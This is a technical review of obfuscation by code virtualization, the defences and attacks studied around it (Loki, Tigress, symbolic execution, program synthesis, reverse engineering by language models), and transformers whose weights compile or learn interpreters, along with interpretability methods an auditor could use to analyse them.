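### Protections against symbolic execution

In *Obfuscation*, Ollivier, Bardin and colleagues (2019) reviewed defences against symbolic execution and found that most standard obfuscation does little to stop it. The exception was nesting three interpreters, which Salwan's team had already found makes the program very slow.

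Their review also helps explain the conflicting results on MBA. In their experience, MBA is a strong defence when an analyst asks whether two formulas are equal for every input, but much weaker when the analyst only needs one input that reaches a branch, because the solver can stop at the first one it finds.

Other defences hide the code that runs for a particular input. A program can compare a hash of the input with a stored value and use the input as the key to decrypt the code that follows. Pushan could show that such a branch exists, but it would find only encrypted bytes there. Another technique overwrites an upcoming instruction with a jump if the input has a particular value. The program contains no conditional jump at that point, so the symbolic engine doesn't detect a second path to explore.

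Defences that only make code harder to read have almost no effect on black-box methods. Xyntia's success rate was 95.4% both on formulas protected with MBA and on formulas with extra paths designed to overwhelm symbolic execution. To stop it, Menguy and colleagues had to change what each handler computes. They split simple operations into complicated parts that give the right answer only when added together. With an hour per handler, Xyntia recovered 13 of the 15 handlers in the easiest set, 3 of 15 in the next and 1 of 15 in the hardest.

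### How Loki combines the defences

Blazytko also helped design Loki, an obfuscator designed to resist both synthesis and symbolic execution at once (Schloegel, Blazytko and colleagues, *Loki*, 2022). The measurements here come from the team's technical report, *Hardening Code Obfuscation Against Automated Attacks* (2021).

Each Loki handler contains three to five operations and uses a key k to choose between them. With two operations, a handler could look like this:

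f(x, y, k) = e₀(k)·(x + y) + e₁(k)·(x − y)

For one key, e₀ is 1 and e₁ is 0, so the result is x + y. For the other key, it is x − y. The handler computes both every time, so taint analysis marks both as dependent on the input, and slicing backwards from the result keeps both. Loki also makes the key hard to calculate from the code, for example by requiring it to be a factor of a large number. But an analyst who can watch the program run can see the key, and Loki's designers consider this protection their weakest component.

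Loki then disguises the operations and the key tests with MBA. To build its collection of replacements, it generates formulas, groups those that give the same outputs on many inputs, and uses a solver to confirm that the formulas in each group are equal. The grouping is black-box matching, and the solver adds the proof that such matching lacks. In 7,000 handlers, the team counted 5,482 different disguises, compared with 16 in Tigress, which is few enough that an analyst could write simplification rules by hand.

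The last defence combines several steps of the hidden program. Suppose the program runs these three lines:

```
d = a + b
b = a * d
d = b or d
```

Tigress can also put several operations in one handler, but they usually have separate outputs, so an attacker can infer them one at a time. Loki substitutes each result into the next line and produces a single output:

d = (a·(a + b)) or (a + b)

The attacker now has to find the whole formula at once. With three variables and six operations to choose from, there are at most 54 formulas with one operation, 17,496 with three and 314,928 with four. If a formula's size is its total number of variables and operations, Syntia found only about half of the formulas of size seven in the team's tests. The most common size in Loki's handlers was nine.

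| Attack | What the figure measures | Tigress | Loki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taint analysis | Instructions removed | 44.7% | 17.5% |
| Backward slicing, key known | Instructions removed | 22.4% | 7.6% |
| Symbolic execution, key known | Handlers simplified | 30.6% | 17.9% |
| Symbolic execution, key unknown | Handlers simplified | No key to find | 0% |
| Synthesis with Syntia, key known | Operations recovered | 67.8% | 18.9% |

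The baseline is Tigress, not Loki with its defences switched off, so other differences between the two products may contribute to the gap. Schloegel and colleagues also tested Loki's defences separately. The handlers in the symbolic execution test computed only simple operations, and those in the synthesis test had no MBA, so an attacker facing the full product would probably do worse than in these tests. But the synthesis attack used Syntia, and Xyntia would probably have recovered more than 18.9%.

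Loki's protected programs ran 301 to 482 times slower than the originals, but still faster than the same programs under VMProtect. The prototype doesn't support virtual jumps, so loops must be fully unrolled before protection. It also isn't designed to hide the interpreter's structure, so its results apply to individual handlers, not to recovering a control-flow graph.

### Language models as reverse engineers

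In the VirusTotal case, Claude Opus 4.6 only shortened code that Pushan had already recovered. Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* (2026) describes a test in which the same model had to do the whole job. Elastic sells security products and runs its own automated malware analysis, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

The task was to recover the password "r3v3rs3!" from a small program that scrambles its input in four rounds and compares the result with eight stored bytes. Elastic protected the program with different combinations of Tigress settings. The model could use the disassembler IDA Pro and write scripts, but it was not supposed to run the program. The model solved 8 of 20 versions, including the unprotected one, and none of the seven with the heaviest protection. Two further versions hung and received no score.

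| Protection | Solved | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | $0.43 | 2 minutes |
| MBA | Yes | $0.47 | 2 minutes |
| Virtualization | Yes | $6.00 | 25 minutes |
| Virtualization and MBA | Yes | $3.85 | 19 minutes |
| Virtualization and encoded constants | No | About $5 | Stopped |
| Two nested interpreters | No | About $6 | Stopped |

Adding MBA to virtualization made the task cheaper, which suggests that single runs vary a lot. When Elastic repeated the solved versions with the strongest settings, the model solved them all again, though one cost 4.5 times as much. Elastic says the model succeeded on virtualized code because Tigress's handlers stay small and easy to analyze. With two nested interpreters, the model recovered the handlers and bytecode of one but used most of its budget doing so. Another instance of the same model decided when to stop a run, so the failures depended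 on that decision and the budget as well as the difficulty of the code. They are also a poor guide to what newer models can do.

Elastic then used the model to write new defences against itself. One of them scattered the password check over 20 of 3,000 similar functions. Every function ended with the same instructions for choosing the next one, so the model found all the constants with one pattern search, much as Rolles had matched handlers in 2009. It recovered the password in under 12 minutes, for $2.56. Elastic then varied those instructions and added 91 decoys to the chain of functions that runs. This time the model spent 46 minutes and $8.83, and returned the eight stored bytes instead of the password.

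An and colleagues give a language model a much narrower task: recognising the parts of an interpreter in machine code. Their tool labels these parts as Tigress creates the interpreter, which produces training data without manual work. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 24,010 samples. It identified the role of a block, such as dispatcher or handler, with 99.8% accuracy, and the type of dispatch with 91.7%.

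The training and test data both came from Tigress, so the result doesn't show that the model would recognise the parts of VMProtect. The model also doesn't determine what any handler computes, but it could help an analyst find the code for a tool like Syntia to analyse.

### When samples are enough

To use synthesis, an analyst has to isolate a unit of code, know its inputs and outputs, and be able to run it on chosen values. If the unit ends halfway through a calculation, the synthesized formula may be correct but meaningless. The unit also has to give the same output whenever its inputs, including any values it reads from memory, are the same.

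These searches work only if the unit's behaviour has a short description, however long its code is. Encryption routines don't have one that they could find. The searches can also return a short description that is false, if the samples miss a rare exception. If a handler returns x + y except when x is one particular 32-bit number, 100 random samples have about a 1 in 43 million chance of including that number, so the search will almost certainly return x + y.

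Finally, the search language must be able to express the answer. Blazytko and colleagues tried Syntia on an eight-line formula from a commercial copy-protection system. The formula equals x xor 92, and Syntia solved it in four seconds, but only after they had added all 256 possible byte values to its language. This doesn't work for larger numbers, because every new symbol gives the search more formulas to try. Xyntia normally has only the constant 1 and must build 3 as 1 + 1 + 1. When Menguy and colleagues gave it 100 constants, the share of formulas it recovered correctly fell by half.

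## Transformers with an interpreter written into their weights

The analysts in the cases so far began with machine code and had to work out that it contained an interpreter. A few transformers contain an interpreter because researchers calculated the weights to implement one. The researchers published their designs, so nobody has to recover them from the weights. But the designs show where each part of a virtualized program is located in a network, and so which parts an analyst without the design could hope to find.

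### One instruction in a loop

*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput et al., 2023) builds a transformer around a single instruction, SUBLEQ(a, b, c). The instruction subtracts the value in memory slot a from the value in slot b and stores the result in slot b. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to line c; otherwise, it continues to the next line. With unlimited memory, this one instruction is enough to write any program.

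Kinder's small program, without its final call to an outside function, takes four such lines. Slot 0 holds x, slot 1 holds y (which starts at 10), slot 2 holds −1 and slot 3 holds 0:

| Line | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | SUBLEQ(2, 1, 1) | y = 10 − (−1) = 11 |
| 1 | SUBLEQ(2, 1, 2) | y = 12 |
| 2 | SUBLEQ(3, 0, 4) | leaves x as it is; jumps to line 4 if x is zero or less |
| 3 | SUBLEQ(2, 1, 4) | y = 13 |
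| 4 | end | |

The network's input is a grid of numbers with one column per token. Some columns hold the program's lines, others hold its memory, and the rest are a scratchpad for intermediate results. Each pass through the nine layers executes one line, and its output is the input to the next pass. A longer program therefore needs more columns and passes, but no extra layers. A co-author, writing as dimitrisp in *Can You Train a Computer?*, compares a pass to a processor's clock cycle and recalls that Giannou and Rajput picked the weights by hand.

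Every column carries its own position in binary, with −1 in place of 0. The virtual program counter (VPC) is a copy of one of these codes, stored in the scratchpad. To fetch a line, an attention head multiplies the VPC's code by each column's code, entry by entry, and adds up the products. With eight columns, position 5 is (+1, −1, +1), which scores 3 against itself. Position 4 is (+1, −1, −1), which scores 1, the highest score of any wrong position. If the scores are scaled up enough, softmax, the function that turns scores into proportions, then gives nearly all the weight to the highest score.

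The scratchpad column holds the same code and matches too, so the head returns the average of the scratchpad's old content and the new content. The MLP layer doubles this average and subtracts the old content. If the old value is 4 and the new one is 10, the average is 7, and 2·7 − 4 = 10. This lets a transformer overwrite a value even though its layers can only add to the residual stream.

For jumps, the network needs to know whether a value v is zero or less. If v is a whole number, two neurons are enough:

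flag = 1 − max(0, v) + max(0, v − 1)

The flag is 1 if v is zero or less and 0 otherwise. The same two neurons computed Kinder's whole program directly in the first section, where the output was 13 − flag. Here, a few more neurons use the flag to choose between the jump target and the next line.

Giannou and colleagues also replace the subtraction with a choice from a list of functions written into the weights, such as matrix multiplication. Each function is a handler in the sense used for obfuscators. With these functions, a network of at most 13 layers can invert matrices or train a small neural network described in its input.

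### Percepta's WebAssembly interpreter

In March 2026 the company Percepta announced a transformer that runs WebAssembly, a standard low-level instruction set that compilers can produce from C programs. According to *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026), it executes millions of steps correctly and solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes by running a compiled solver. The network is tiny, with seven layers of 18 attention heads each, and every head compares tokens using just two numbers. The published code implies 63,504 weights in those layers, not counting the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back.

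The program goes into the prompt. As the network runs it, it appends a record of each step to the text. This is what happens when it adds 3 and 5:

| Instruction in the prompt | What the network appends | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| push the constant 3 | 03 00 00 00, commit +1 | 3 |
| push the constant 5 | 05 00 00 00, commit +1 | 3, 5 |
| add | 08 00 00 00, commit −1 | 8 |
| output | out(08) | |

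Each value is a 32-bit number written as four bytes, lowest byte first. The commit token ends the step, and its +1 or −1 matches the change in the number of values on the stack. An instruction takes at most five tokens.

The WebAssembly in the prompt corresponds to an obfuscator's bytecode. Unlike an ordinary interpreter, a transformer can't overwrite memory, because it can't change earlier tokens. To read a memory address, its attention heads have to find the last value the network recorded for it.

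The network recomputes the VPC from the changes recorded so far rather than storing it as a single number. A head that gives every token the same score returns the average of their values, and multiplying that average by the number of tokens gives the sum. If four tokens record moves of +1, +1, +1 and −2, the average is 0.25, so the VPC is 1. The network tracks stack depth the same way.

Tzamos explains these lookups and sums in more detail than the arithmetic. Percepta's handlers are probably in its MLP layers, because two imitations have theirs there. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, on austegard.com, describes a rebuild that a software architect and an AI system made from Percepta's post alone. Its attention heads fetch instructions and operands, and its MLP layers select and carry out the operation. It has 12 opcodes, 964 parameters and five working heads, and its traces matched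 those of an ordinary interpreter token for token on every test program. The code, which oaustegard published as *llm-as-computer*, has since grown to 55 opcodes. The other imitation, *WASM Interpreter Transformer*, also does its arithmetic and logic in MLP neurons.

### How attention fetches address i

To find a value in memory, the network gives every stored value a key, a pair of numbers calculated from its address j. The key is (2j, −j²). A head that needs address i forms the query (i, 1), multiplies it by each key entry by entry, and adds the products:

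score = 2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

The i² is the same for every key, so the score is highest when (i − j)² is zero, which means j = i.

Percepta's post prints the key as (2j, j²), without the minus sign, and that version doesn't work. These are the scores for a query for address 3:

| Address j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with −j² | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Score with +j² | 7 | 16 | 27 | 40 | 55 |

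With the plus sign, the head would always return the value at the highest address. The rebuild uses the minus sign.

The corrected key still doesn't distinguish between successive writes to the same address. If a program stores 7 at address 3 and later stores 9 there, both records have the same key and the same score. Tzamos says that the head averages ties, so it would return 8. The network needs the latest value, so the keys must also depend on time. Adding a tiny amount that grows with each token to the second number would be enough, as long as the amount stays below 1, the gap between the right address and its neighbours.

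The keys have only two numbers to make lookups fast. Each key is a point in a plane, and the highest-scoring key is always on the outer edge of the set of points, so a program can find it without scoring every token. Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor. In the rebuild, this shortcut made lookups 35 times faster at 50,000 entries.

### Whether Percepta trained the weights

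Accounts of Percepta's work differ on where the weights came from. Maxim AI's *Computation Beyond Tool Use* says Percepta trained a small transformer. The page for *Loom*, a later looped transformer, compares it with Percepta's and lists Percepta's weights as "constructed or trained, unspecified". The rebuild is based on the assumption that Percepta compiled the weights, meaning that a program calculated them from a description of the interpreter.

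The weights were compiled, although Tzamos misleadingly writes in the original post that the model "learns an interpreter", which sounds like training. The next sentence of the post mentions "the compilation machinery we built for generating those weights", and elsewhere the post says that Percepta implemented the interpreter in the weights. Percepta's index, *Field Notes* (2026), also says that the company built a computer inside a transformer. The strongest evidence is Percepta's public code repository, which the company describes as a tool to "compile programs directly into transformer weights".

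That description also goes further than the March post, in which the weights contained only the interpreter. Tzamos suggested there that arbitrary programs could "in principle" go into the weights too, without appearing in the prompt. A later Percepta post, *Constructing an LLM-Computer*, seems to be about putting programs into the weights. PulseAugur's AI-generated summary, *Percepta Research builds LLM-Computer by converting programs to transformer weights*, describes it as turning traditional programs into weights but gives no method or results, so it adds little to the repository's description.

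### A stored program and a specialized one

There are two quite different ways to put a program into weights, and two theoretical papers from 2026 give an example of each.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, stores the program as data. The paper is about why networks with small weights generalize well, and its proof needs a looped transformer that holds any given program in as few nonzero weights as possible. Musat encodes the program's bits in a square block of weights by choosing which entries are zero and which have a single fixed nonzero value.

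A small circuit reads the block one entry at a time. It keeps two counters, one for the row and one for the column. If the fixed value is 1, the circuit takes the current column, adds 1 in the current row, subtracts 1 everywhere, replaces negative numbers with zero, and adds up what is left. For the column (1, 0, 1) and the third row, this gives

(1, 0, 1) + (0, 0, 1) − (1, 1, 1) = (0, −1, 1),

which adds up to 1 once the −1 becomes 0. That is the entry in the third row. For the second row, the result is (0, 0, 0), which also gives the right entry. The network copies the stored string into its context (the columns it works on), and a fixed set of weights then runs it there as a universal machine.

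This is nearly full virtualization, with both the bytecode and the interpreter in the weights. It passes the substitution test from the first section. Replacing the block with one that encodes another program of the same length changes what the network does, but the universal machine and the circuit that reads the block stay the same.

*Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) uses no stored program. It proves that a transformer that writes out intermediate steps can run textbook algorithms almost as efficiently as an ordinary computer. In its first construction, each line of the program has its own group of attention heads, and the weights fix the addresses that the line uses. All the groups fetch their operands at every step. The network compares the VPC with each line number, which gives 1 for the current line and 0 for the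 others, and an MLP layer passes on only the operands fetched by the current line's group.

The result looks a lot like the specialized version of Kinder's interpreter, which has a separate copy of a handler for each VPC value. The VPC remains because something has to select the active line, but it no longer has any bytecode to point to. The network also resembles Loki's handlers, with the VPC in place of the key that selects an operation.

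| Network | Where the program is | What a longer program adds |
|---|---|---|
| Giannou's | Input | Columns of input |
| Percepta's, March 2026 | Prompt | Tokens in the prompt |
| Musat's | Pattern of nonzero weights | A larger block of weights |
| Li and Svete's | Attention heads with fixed addresses | More groups of heads |

An auditor who finds a VPC in a network therefore can't conclude that the network also has bytecode. Both constructions are theoretical, and neither shows that training would produce such a network. Musat states that the result concerns the best possible weights and doesn't cover how training would find them.

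### What an analyst could recover

Nobody in these cases tried to recover an interpreter without knowing its design, so we can only infer from the designs how well the software techniques would work.

To find the handlers, an analyst would have to compare traces of the activations rather than of the operations. In a standard transformer, every weight in a layer takes part in every pass, so there are no jumps between handlers where the analyst could cut the trace. A list of the multiplications and additions would look the same for every hidden program, apart from its length, and only the activations would differ.

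The chosen-instruction attack on commercial obfuscators carries over more easily. Anyone who has Percepta's network can give it a one-line program, vary the operands, and record which MLP neurons respond. They don't need anchors to find the relevant part of the trace because the network writes out the result of every step. In the rebuild, each opcode has its own row in an MLP layer, so the recorded responses should separate the handlers quite well. Synthesis from inputs and outputs could then identify the simple handlers, though it could still miss rare exceptions.

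Some designs have no separate handlers to find. *Loom* has 22 opcodes, but all of them pass through one shared subtraction and differ only in how the network prepares the operands. Giannou's SUBLEQ machine has no opcodes, since every line is the same instruction. An analyst who identified its only handler would learn nothing about a particular program, because the program consists entirely of the operands and the order of the lines.

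The bytecode for Giannou's and Percepta's networks is trivial to read because it is in the input. Percepta's is in WebAssembly, which is publicly documented, so an auditor could analyze the program with ordinary tools without examining the network. The auditor would still not know whether the network follows the program exactly. Musat's network hides the program better, but it has to copy the program into the context before running it. An analyst could stop the loop after the copy and read the program from the context, much as the automatic unpackers of 2009 copied decrypted code out of memory. To understand the program, the analyst would still need to know the instruction set of the universal machine it was written for.

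Specialization looks promising in theory. In Percepta's network, the prompt can't change once the run has started, so the bytecode stays fixed, as specialization requires. The heads that fetch instructions therefore always return the same result for a given VPC value, and a tool could write that result into the weights. The tool would have to leave memory reads in place, since they depend on what the program has computed. Because the same layers run every line, it would also have to keep a separate record for each VPC value to avoid domain flattening.

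Percepta's repository is the closest thing to a demonstration, but its description doesn't make clear whether the tool simplifies the interpreter or compiles each program from scratch. Either way, the tool starts from the program's source, whereas an auditor has to start from the weights. Tracr, an earlier compiler, also starts from source, turning programs in the small language RASP into transformers. Researchers have used its output to train decompilers that turn weights back into programs.

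### Clean weights and exact arithmetic

Success on these networks would be weak evidence of success on trained ones, where features often share directions. Li, Svete and colleagues give each operand and intermediate result its own part of the residual stream so that values can't interfere. In the rebuild, 13 of the 18 head slots are unused.

The arithmetic is also unusually exact. Percepta's construction uses hard-max attention, in which the highest score gets all the weight, while ordinary transformers use softmax. If softmax were applied directly to the scores in the address lookup, the right address would get only about 56% of the weight, because its neighbours score 1 less. Multiplying all the scores by 10 raises this to 99.99%. Giannou's proof similarly makes the error as small as needed by increasing the scale. *Loom* includes a correction step because its attention outputs drift away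 from exactly +1 and −1.

Rounding can still cause errors with hard-max. The scores grow with the square of the address, and a 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number only up to 16,777,216, which is 4,096 squared. Once addresses reach a few thousand, 32-bit arithmetic may not preserve the gap of 1, so a longer run needs higher precision or a different key. Tzamos's claim that a correct compiled Sudoku solver means correct execution by the transformer holds only while the arithmetic keeps neighbouring addresses apart. An auditor would therefore have to check the number format as well as the program.

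Giannou and colleagues warn that their method of building networks has nothing in common with how real language models are trained. The rebuild's makers saw a small example of the difference when they tried to train the same kind of machine instead of compiling it. The network learned to fetch both operands from the stack but had trouble learning to add them, so at best it got 39 of 50 traces completely right.

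## Transformers trained to run programs

The rebuilt Percepta machine added unreliably when it was trained instead of compiled. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had much more success with an ordinary transformer in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*. They designed a small programming language, MicroPy, and trained the model to execute MicroPy programs one step at a time.

### MicroPy

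MicroPy has conditionals, recursive procedures, and objects whose attributes a program can change. It has no built-in arithmetic. A number is a chain of objects, one for each bit, and a program adds two numbers by moving along both chains.

The model's input lists the procedures, the expressions they consist of, the current values and a stack of unfinished calls. Suppose that foo and bar both return their argument unchanged, and that the program is foo(bar(obj1)). In a slightly simplified notation, the input then contains these definitions:

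```
Exp1 = bar(obj1)
Exp2 = foo(Exp1)
Exp3 = look up x     (the body of foo)
Exp4 = look up x     (the body of bar)
```

The run starts at Exp2. The first half goes like this:

| Current item | What replaces it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exp2 | foo(Exp1) | List of expressions |
| Exp1, as the argument of foo | bar(obj1) | List of expressions |
| bar(obj1) | A frame with x = obj1, and Exp4 to evaluate inside it | List of procedures |
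| Exp4 | look up x | List of expressions |
| look up x | obj1 | The frame |
| The finished frame | obj1 | A fixed rule |

The first five rows are retrievals, in which the model copies something from elsewhere in its input. The last is a rewriting step, which simplifies what is already on the stack. Another rewriting rule turns If(a, b, c) into b when a is true and into c otherwise. The language has only a few kinds of step, so training can cover all of them.

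A long run would soon overflow the context, the text the model can read at once. Percepta's network keeps a record of every step, but Xu and colleagues use a scaffold called PENCIL that erases finished work. PENCIL is ordinary code outside the model. When the model has written a result, PENCIL deletes the working that led to it:

earlier text + working + result → earlier text + result

In the example, obj1 replaces the frame for bar as the argument of foo. The context therefore grows with how much a program has to store, and a program can run for a long time without filling it.

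The model has 59.5 million parameters in ten layers and reads at most 4,096 tokens. Xu and colleagues trained it on single steps from randomly generated programs, whose traces they capped at 128 lines. A second generator built programs that reach particular stack arrangements, because random programs rarely produce some of them. The test used 252 human-written programs that copy and flip bits, add, multiply, and check or solve small logic problems. The model got every token right in all 224,708 steps. The longest run, a multiplication, had 7,552 trace lines, 59 times the training limit.

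This is good evidence that the model learned MicroPy's rules rather than memorising programs, although it comes from a single training run. The 59-fold increase is less dramatic than it sounds because it is in the number of steps, and each step is a short task like those in training. No test input exceeded 2,197 tokens.

Xu and colleagues also show what happens when the training examples omit a case. In one example, the model had to merge two lists of attribute changes into a list of 52, longer than any it had written in training. It copied the first 107 tokens correctly, wrote obj182 instead of obj47, and got the remaining 200 or so right. The output was still a valid list, but with one wrong object. In another example, training had never included a procedure without arguments. The model made seven wrong predictions in 3,544 trace lines, and the program failed. The main model handles both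 cases because its training covered them.

Unlike an ordinary copying routine, a learned one can stop working at the 18th entry, so testing each rule on short inputs doesn't show that it holds on long ones. Rare exceptions cause the same problem for Syntia and Xyntia, but in a learned routine the exceptions come from gaps in the training data.

As in Percepta's network, the program is in the context in plain text, but here training produced the interpreter. The equivalent of the VPC is also in plain text, because the end of the stack identifies the expression the model has to evaluate next.

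### A learned instruction set

*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) describes the Neural Language Interpreter, a system that learns its own instruction set, unlike MicroPy, whose designers knew its instructions before training began. The system receives a few pairs of inputs and outputs, such as lists and shifted copies of them. One network, the inductor, turns the pairs into a program, which is a short sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 512. A second network, the executor, applies that program to a new input. The tokens have no meaning until training, which adjusts both networks until the outputs are right. A small penalty discourages the inductor from using many different tokens.

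The executor reads one program token at a time and uses the same weights at every step. It takes the current list and the token, predicts a new list, and feeds this back in for the next step. One token means "skip". If s is the weight on that token, the update is

new list = s · old list + (1 − s) · predicted list,

so s = 1 leaves the list as it was. These are blends because training can't adjust an all-or-nothing choice by small amounts. Each place in the program starts as a mixture of tokens, each place in the list as a mixture of values, and training gradually sharpens both towards single choices.

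In one experiment, the system trained on lists shifted left by one to five places. Macfarlane and colleagues then looked at the programs it had written:

| Shift | Program |
|---|---|
| 1 | 231 |
| 2 | 231 231 |
| 3 | 231 231 231 |
| 4 | 231 476 231 |
| 5 | 231 476 476 |
| 8 (not in training) | 231 231 231 231 476 476 |

Token 231 shifts the list by one place and token 476 by two. The language has more than one way to write the same operation, since a shift of two comes out as 231 231 even though 476 alone would do. VMProtect also has several implementations of a single instruction, but its developers added them deliberately.

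The inductor's first guess rarely works on a new kind of task, so the system searches for a better program by adjusting the mixtures of tokens until the executor reproduces the given examples. It starts from 1,024 or more points and takes 100 steps from each.

| Training tasks | Test tasks | Accuracy of first guess | Accuracy after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts of 1 to 5 | Shifts of 6 to 10 | 0% | 99% |
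| Shifts of 7 to 9 | Shifts of 1 to 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Single operations | Two or more operations combined | 17% | 91% |

The executor can evidently run programs that the inductor can't produce. Other neural methods did much worse on the same tests, and none got above 29% on the combined operations. When Macfarlane and colleagues removed the step-by-step execution, or left either the program or the intermediate lists fully continuous, accuracy on new tasks fell from 97% to between 1% and 5%. So the network's ability to generalise depends on the same properties that make it resemble an interpreter.

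This is the closest learned counterpart of a private bytecode, and the software techniques suit it well. An analyst can carry out the chosen-instruction attack, with no obfuscator to work around, by giving the executor each of the 512 tokens as a one-token program and running it on known lists. Synthesis should also work for the simpler tokens, because each has a clear beginning and end and produces a list that the analyst can read. However, the published programs decode only two tokens, both of them shifts.

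After the search, the system runs the blended program without rounding it to whole tokens, because rounding could change the result. An analyst who writes down the strongest token at each position may therefore read a slightly different program from the one that ran, a problem that has no equivalent in software.

The language is also very limited. Its instructions take no operands, so "add k" would need a separate token for every k. It has no branches, so the VPC is the step number. On DeepCoder, a benchmark of short list-processing programs, the system did about as well as ExeDec, which was trained on the actual source programs. But DeepCoder programs don't branch either, so nobody knows whether training would produce a conditional jump.

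### Following chains of variables

Neither of these papers shows how the weights look anything up. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, study this on a simpler kind of program:

```
b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The last line is a query for the value of z, and the model should answer 8. The real programs have sixteen assignments and a query. Finding the answer requires tracing back through up to four assignments, and many of the lines are irrelevant. The model has 37.8 million parameters in twelve layers and was trained on 450,000 such programs.

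The model learned in three phases. For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56%, because it usually gave the number on the first or second line, where long chains tend to start. Much later, it learned to follow the chains, and accuracy rose above 99.9%. Five more training runs with different random starting points went through the same phases.

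Wu and colleagues trace the number through the model with a causal intervention. They run the model on a copy of the program that starts with, say, b = 3, take the activations from one place, and insert them into the run with b = 8. If the answer changes to 3, that place was carrying the number. In most programs, the number moved along the chain from the 8 to the b in "q = b", then to the q in "z = q", and finally to the query. One attention head in layer 8 took part in the second and third links, so the model reuses at least some of its components, as an interpreter reuses a handler. In programs with four links, the interventions could not trace the number past the second link, although the model also gives correct answers for these programs.

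Variable names and numerical values also occupy different parts of the activations. Wu and colleagues found ten directions in the residual stream that represent numbers and 26 that represent variable names. Swapping activations between two runs along only the number directions had the predicted effect 92.17% of the time, and swapping them along only the name directions did so 87.08% of the time. Based on these results, they describe the residual stream as addressable memory, with attention heads moving values between the places where the program uses them.

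Wu and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information out of activations, to recover all the variables at the end of each line. At the best layer, the probes recovered the complete state in 8.90% of cases and the value of an assigned variable in 30.87%. The model seems to fetch what the query needs without keeping a full table like Kinder's list of values, which holds every variable at all times.

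The model also still uses the old shortcut. When the answer is on line 1, it often moves the number straight to the end of the program instead of passing it along the chain. In programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17, accuracy drops sharply for these answers but stays high for the others. Accuracy on programs of the usual length is 99.9%, so testing only those would not reveal that the model uses two mechanisms.

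### Averaging over program steps

Wu and colleagues chose where to intervene by link in the chain, because the same link falls on different lines in different programs. If they had always used line 5, they would have mixed first links, last links and irrelevant assignments, another case of Kinder's domain flattening.

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones. For the string 01010101, the parity after each bit is 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. If an activation held this value while a network worked through the string, its average over all steps would be one half, the same as for a coin toss. Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, trained a looped transformer on parity and looked at each step separately. On alternating strings, its activations cycled through four states, which fits the pattern above.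 A lookup table with these four states gave the right parity for every alternating string they tried and matched about 93% of the ordinary test set.

Others have measured the errors that merging causes in language models. Researchers often look for the connections that matter for a task by adding up each connection's effect over all the tokens in the input, so a positive effect at one token can cancel a negative effect at another. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) found that in GPT-2 small, such cancellation changed 17.1% of the top-ranked 1% of connections, compared with 3.9% for switching to a different sample of the data.

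In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed additions with questions about which object is in which box. The standard method returned one circuit, a small set of connections that is supposed to explain the behaviour. It scored 0.92 on the additions and 0.70 on the boxes, where 1 means as good as the whole model. But the two tasks hardly share a mechanism. The circuit for additions alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on the additions. The mixed circuit was two circuits added together, and this could not be seen from its high scores. Rai and colleagues suggest first grouping the examples by the connections each one relies on. When the model is an interpreter, the program already provides a grouping.

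### Grouping activations by program position

The three networks in this section define a program position differently:

| Network | Program position | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| MicroPy | The expression under evaluation | Read it at the end of the stack |
| Neural Language Interpreter | The step number | Count the tokens so far |
| Variable chains | The link in the chain | Follow the assignments |

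MicroPy is the best place for a test, because its programs branch and its position is in plain text. The experiment could go like this:

1. Run the binary addition program on many pairs of numbers. At every step, save the activations at the last input token, where the model starts to write its answer.
2. Label each step with the place in the source code that it evaluates. Names like Exp22 won't do as labels, because another program can use the same name for something else.
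3. On half of the runs, train probes to read the carry bit. Train one on all steps together, one for each operation (all the If steps, for example), and one for each place in the source code. Repeat this with random groups of the same sizes, to allow for the effect of group size.
4. On the other half, replace the part of the activations that a probe reads with the same part from a run with the opposite carry. Check whether the model's output changes as it should.

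The comparison between operations and places matters most. Grouping by operation is like keeping one record per handler, and grouping by place is like adding the VPC. If the probes for single places predict and control the carry much better than the probes for operations, the model represents the carry differently in different parts of the program, and an analysis that ignores position will mix those representations together. If grouping by operation works just as well, an auditor can decode each operation once and reuse the result everywhere, as Rolles did with handlers. The addition program returns to the same expressions for every bit, so splitting the groups further by recursion depth would show whether one label per expression is enough.

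No one appears to have published this experiment on a network that runs programs supplied to it. Xu and colleagues report no analysis of activations, though they plan to release the trained model and the test programs. Wu and colleagues come close with their interventions, but they seem to have probed for the full program state with one classifier per layer for all sixteen lines. Separate classifiers for each line might do better than 8.90%. An earlier study, *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), matched a model's activations to the program state at each step, but only after averaging the activations over all layers.

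In the nearest experiment, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (*Inside the Loop*, October 2026) gave looped transformers a shuffled list of links between 16 points and asked which point comes a certain number of hops after a given start. They trained a separate probe for every hop at every layer. In a model that uses a block of four layers eight times, the points on the route became readable one after another. Sesodia and colleagues also copied activations from a run with a different starting point. In two of three trained models, a copy made after the second pass or later always led to the answer for the other starting point. In the third, this happened only from the sixth pass on. So the models use these intermediate points.

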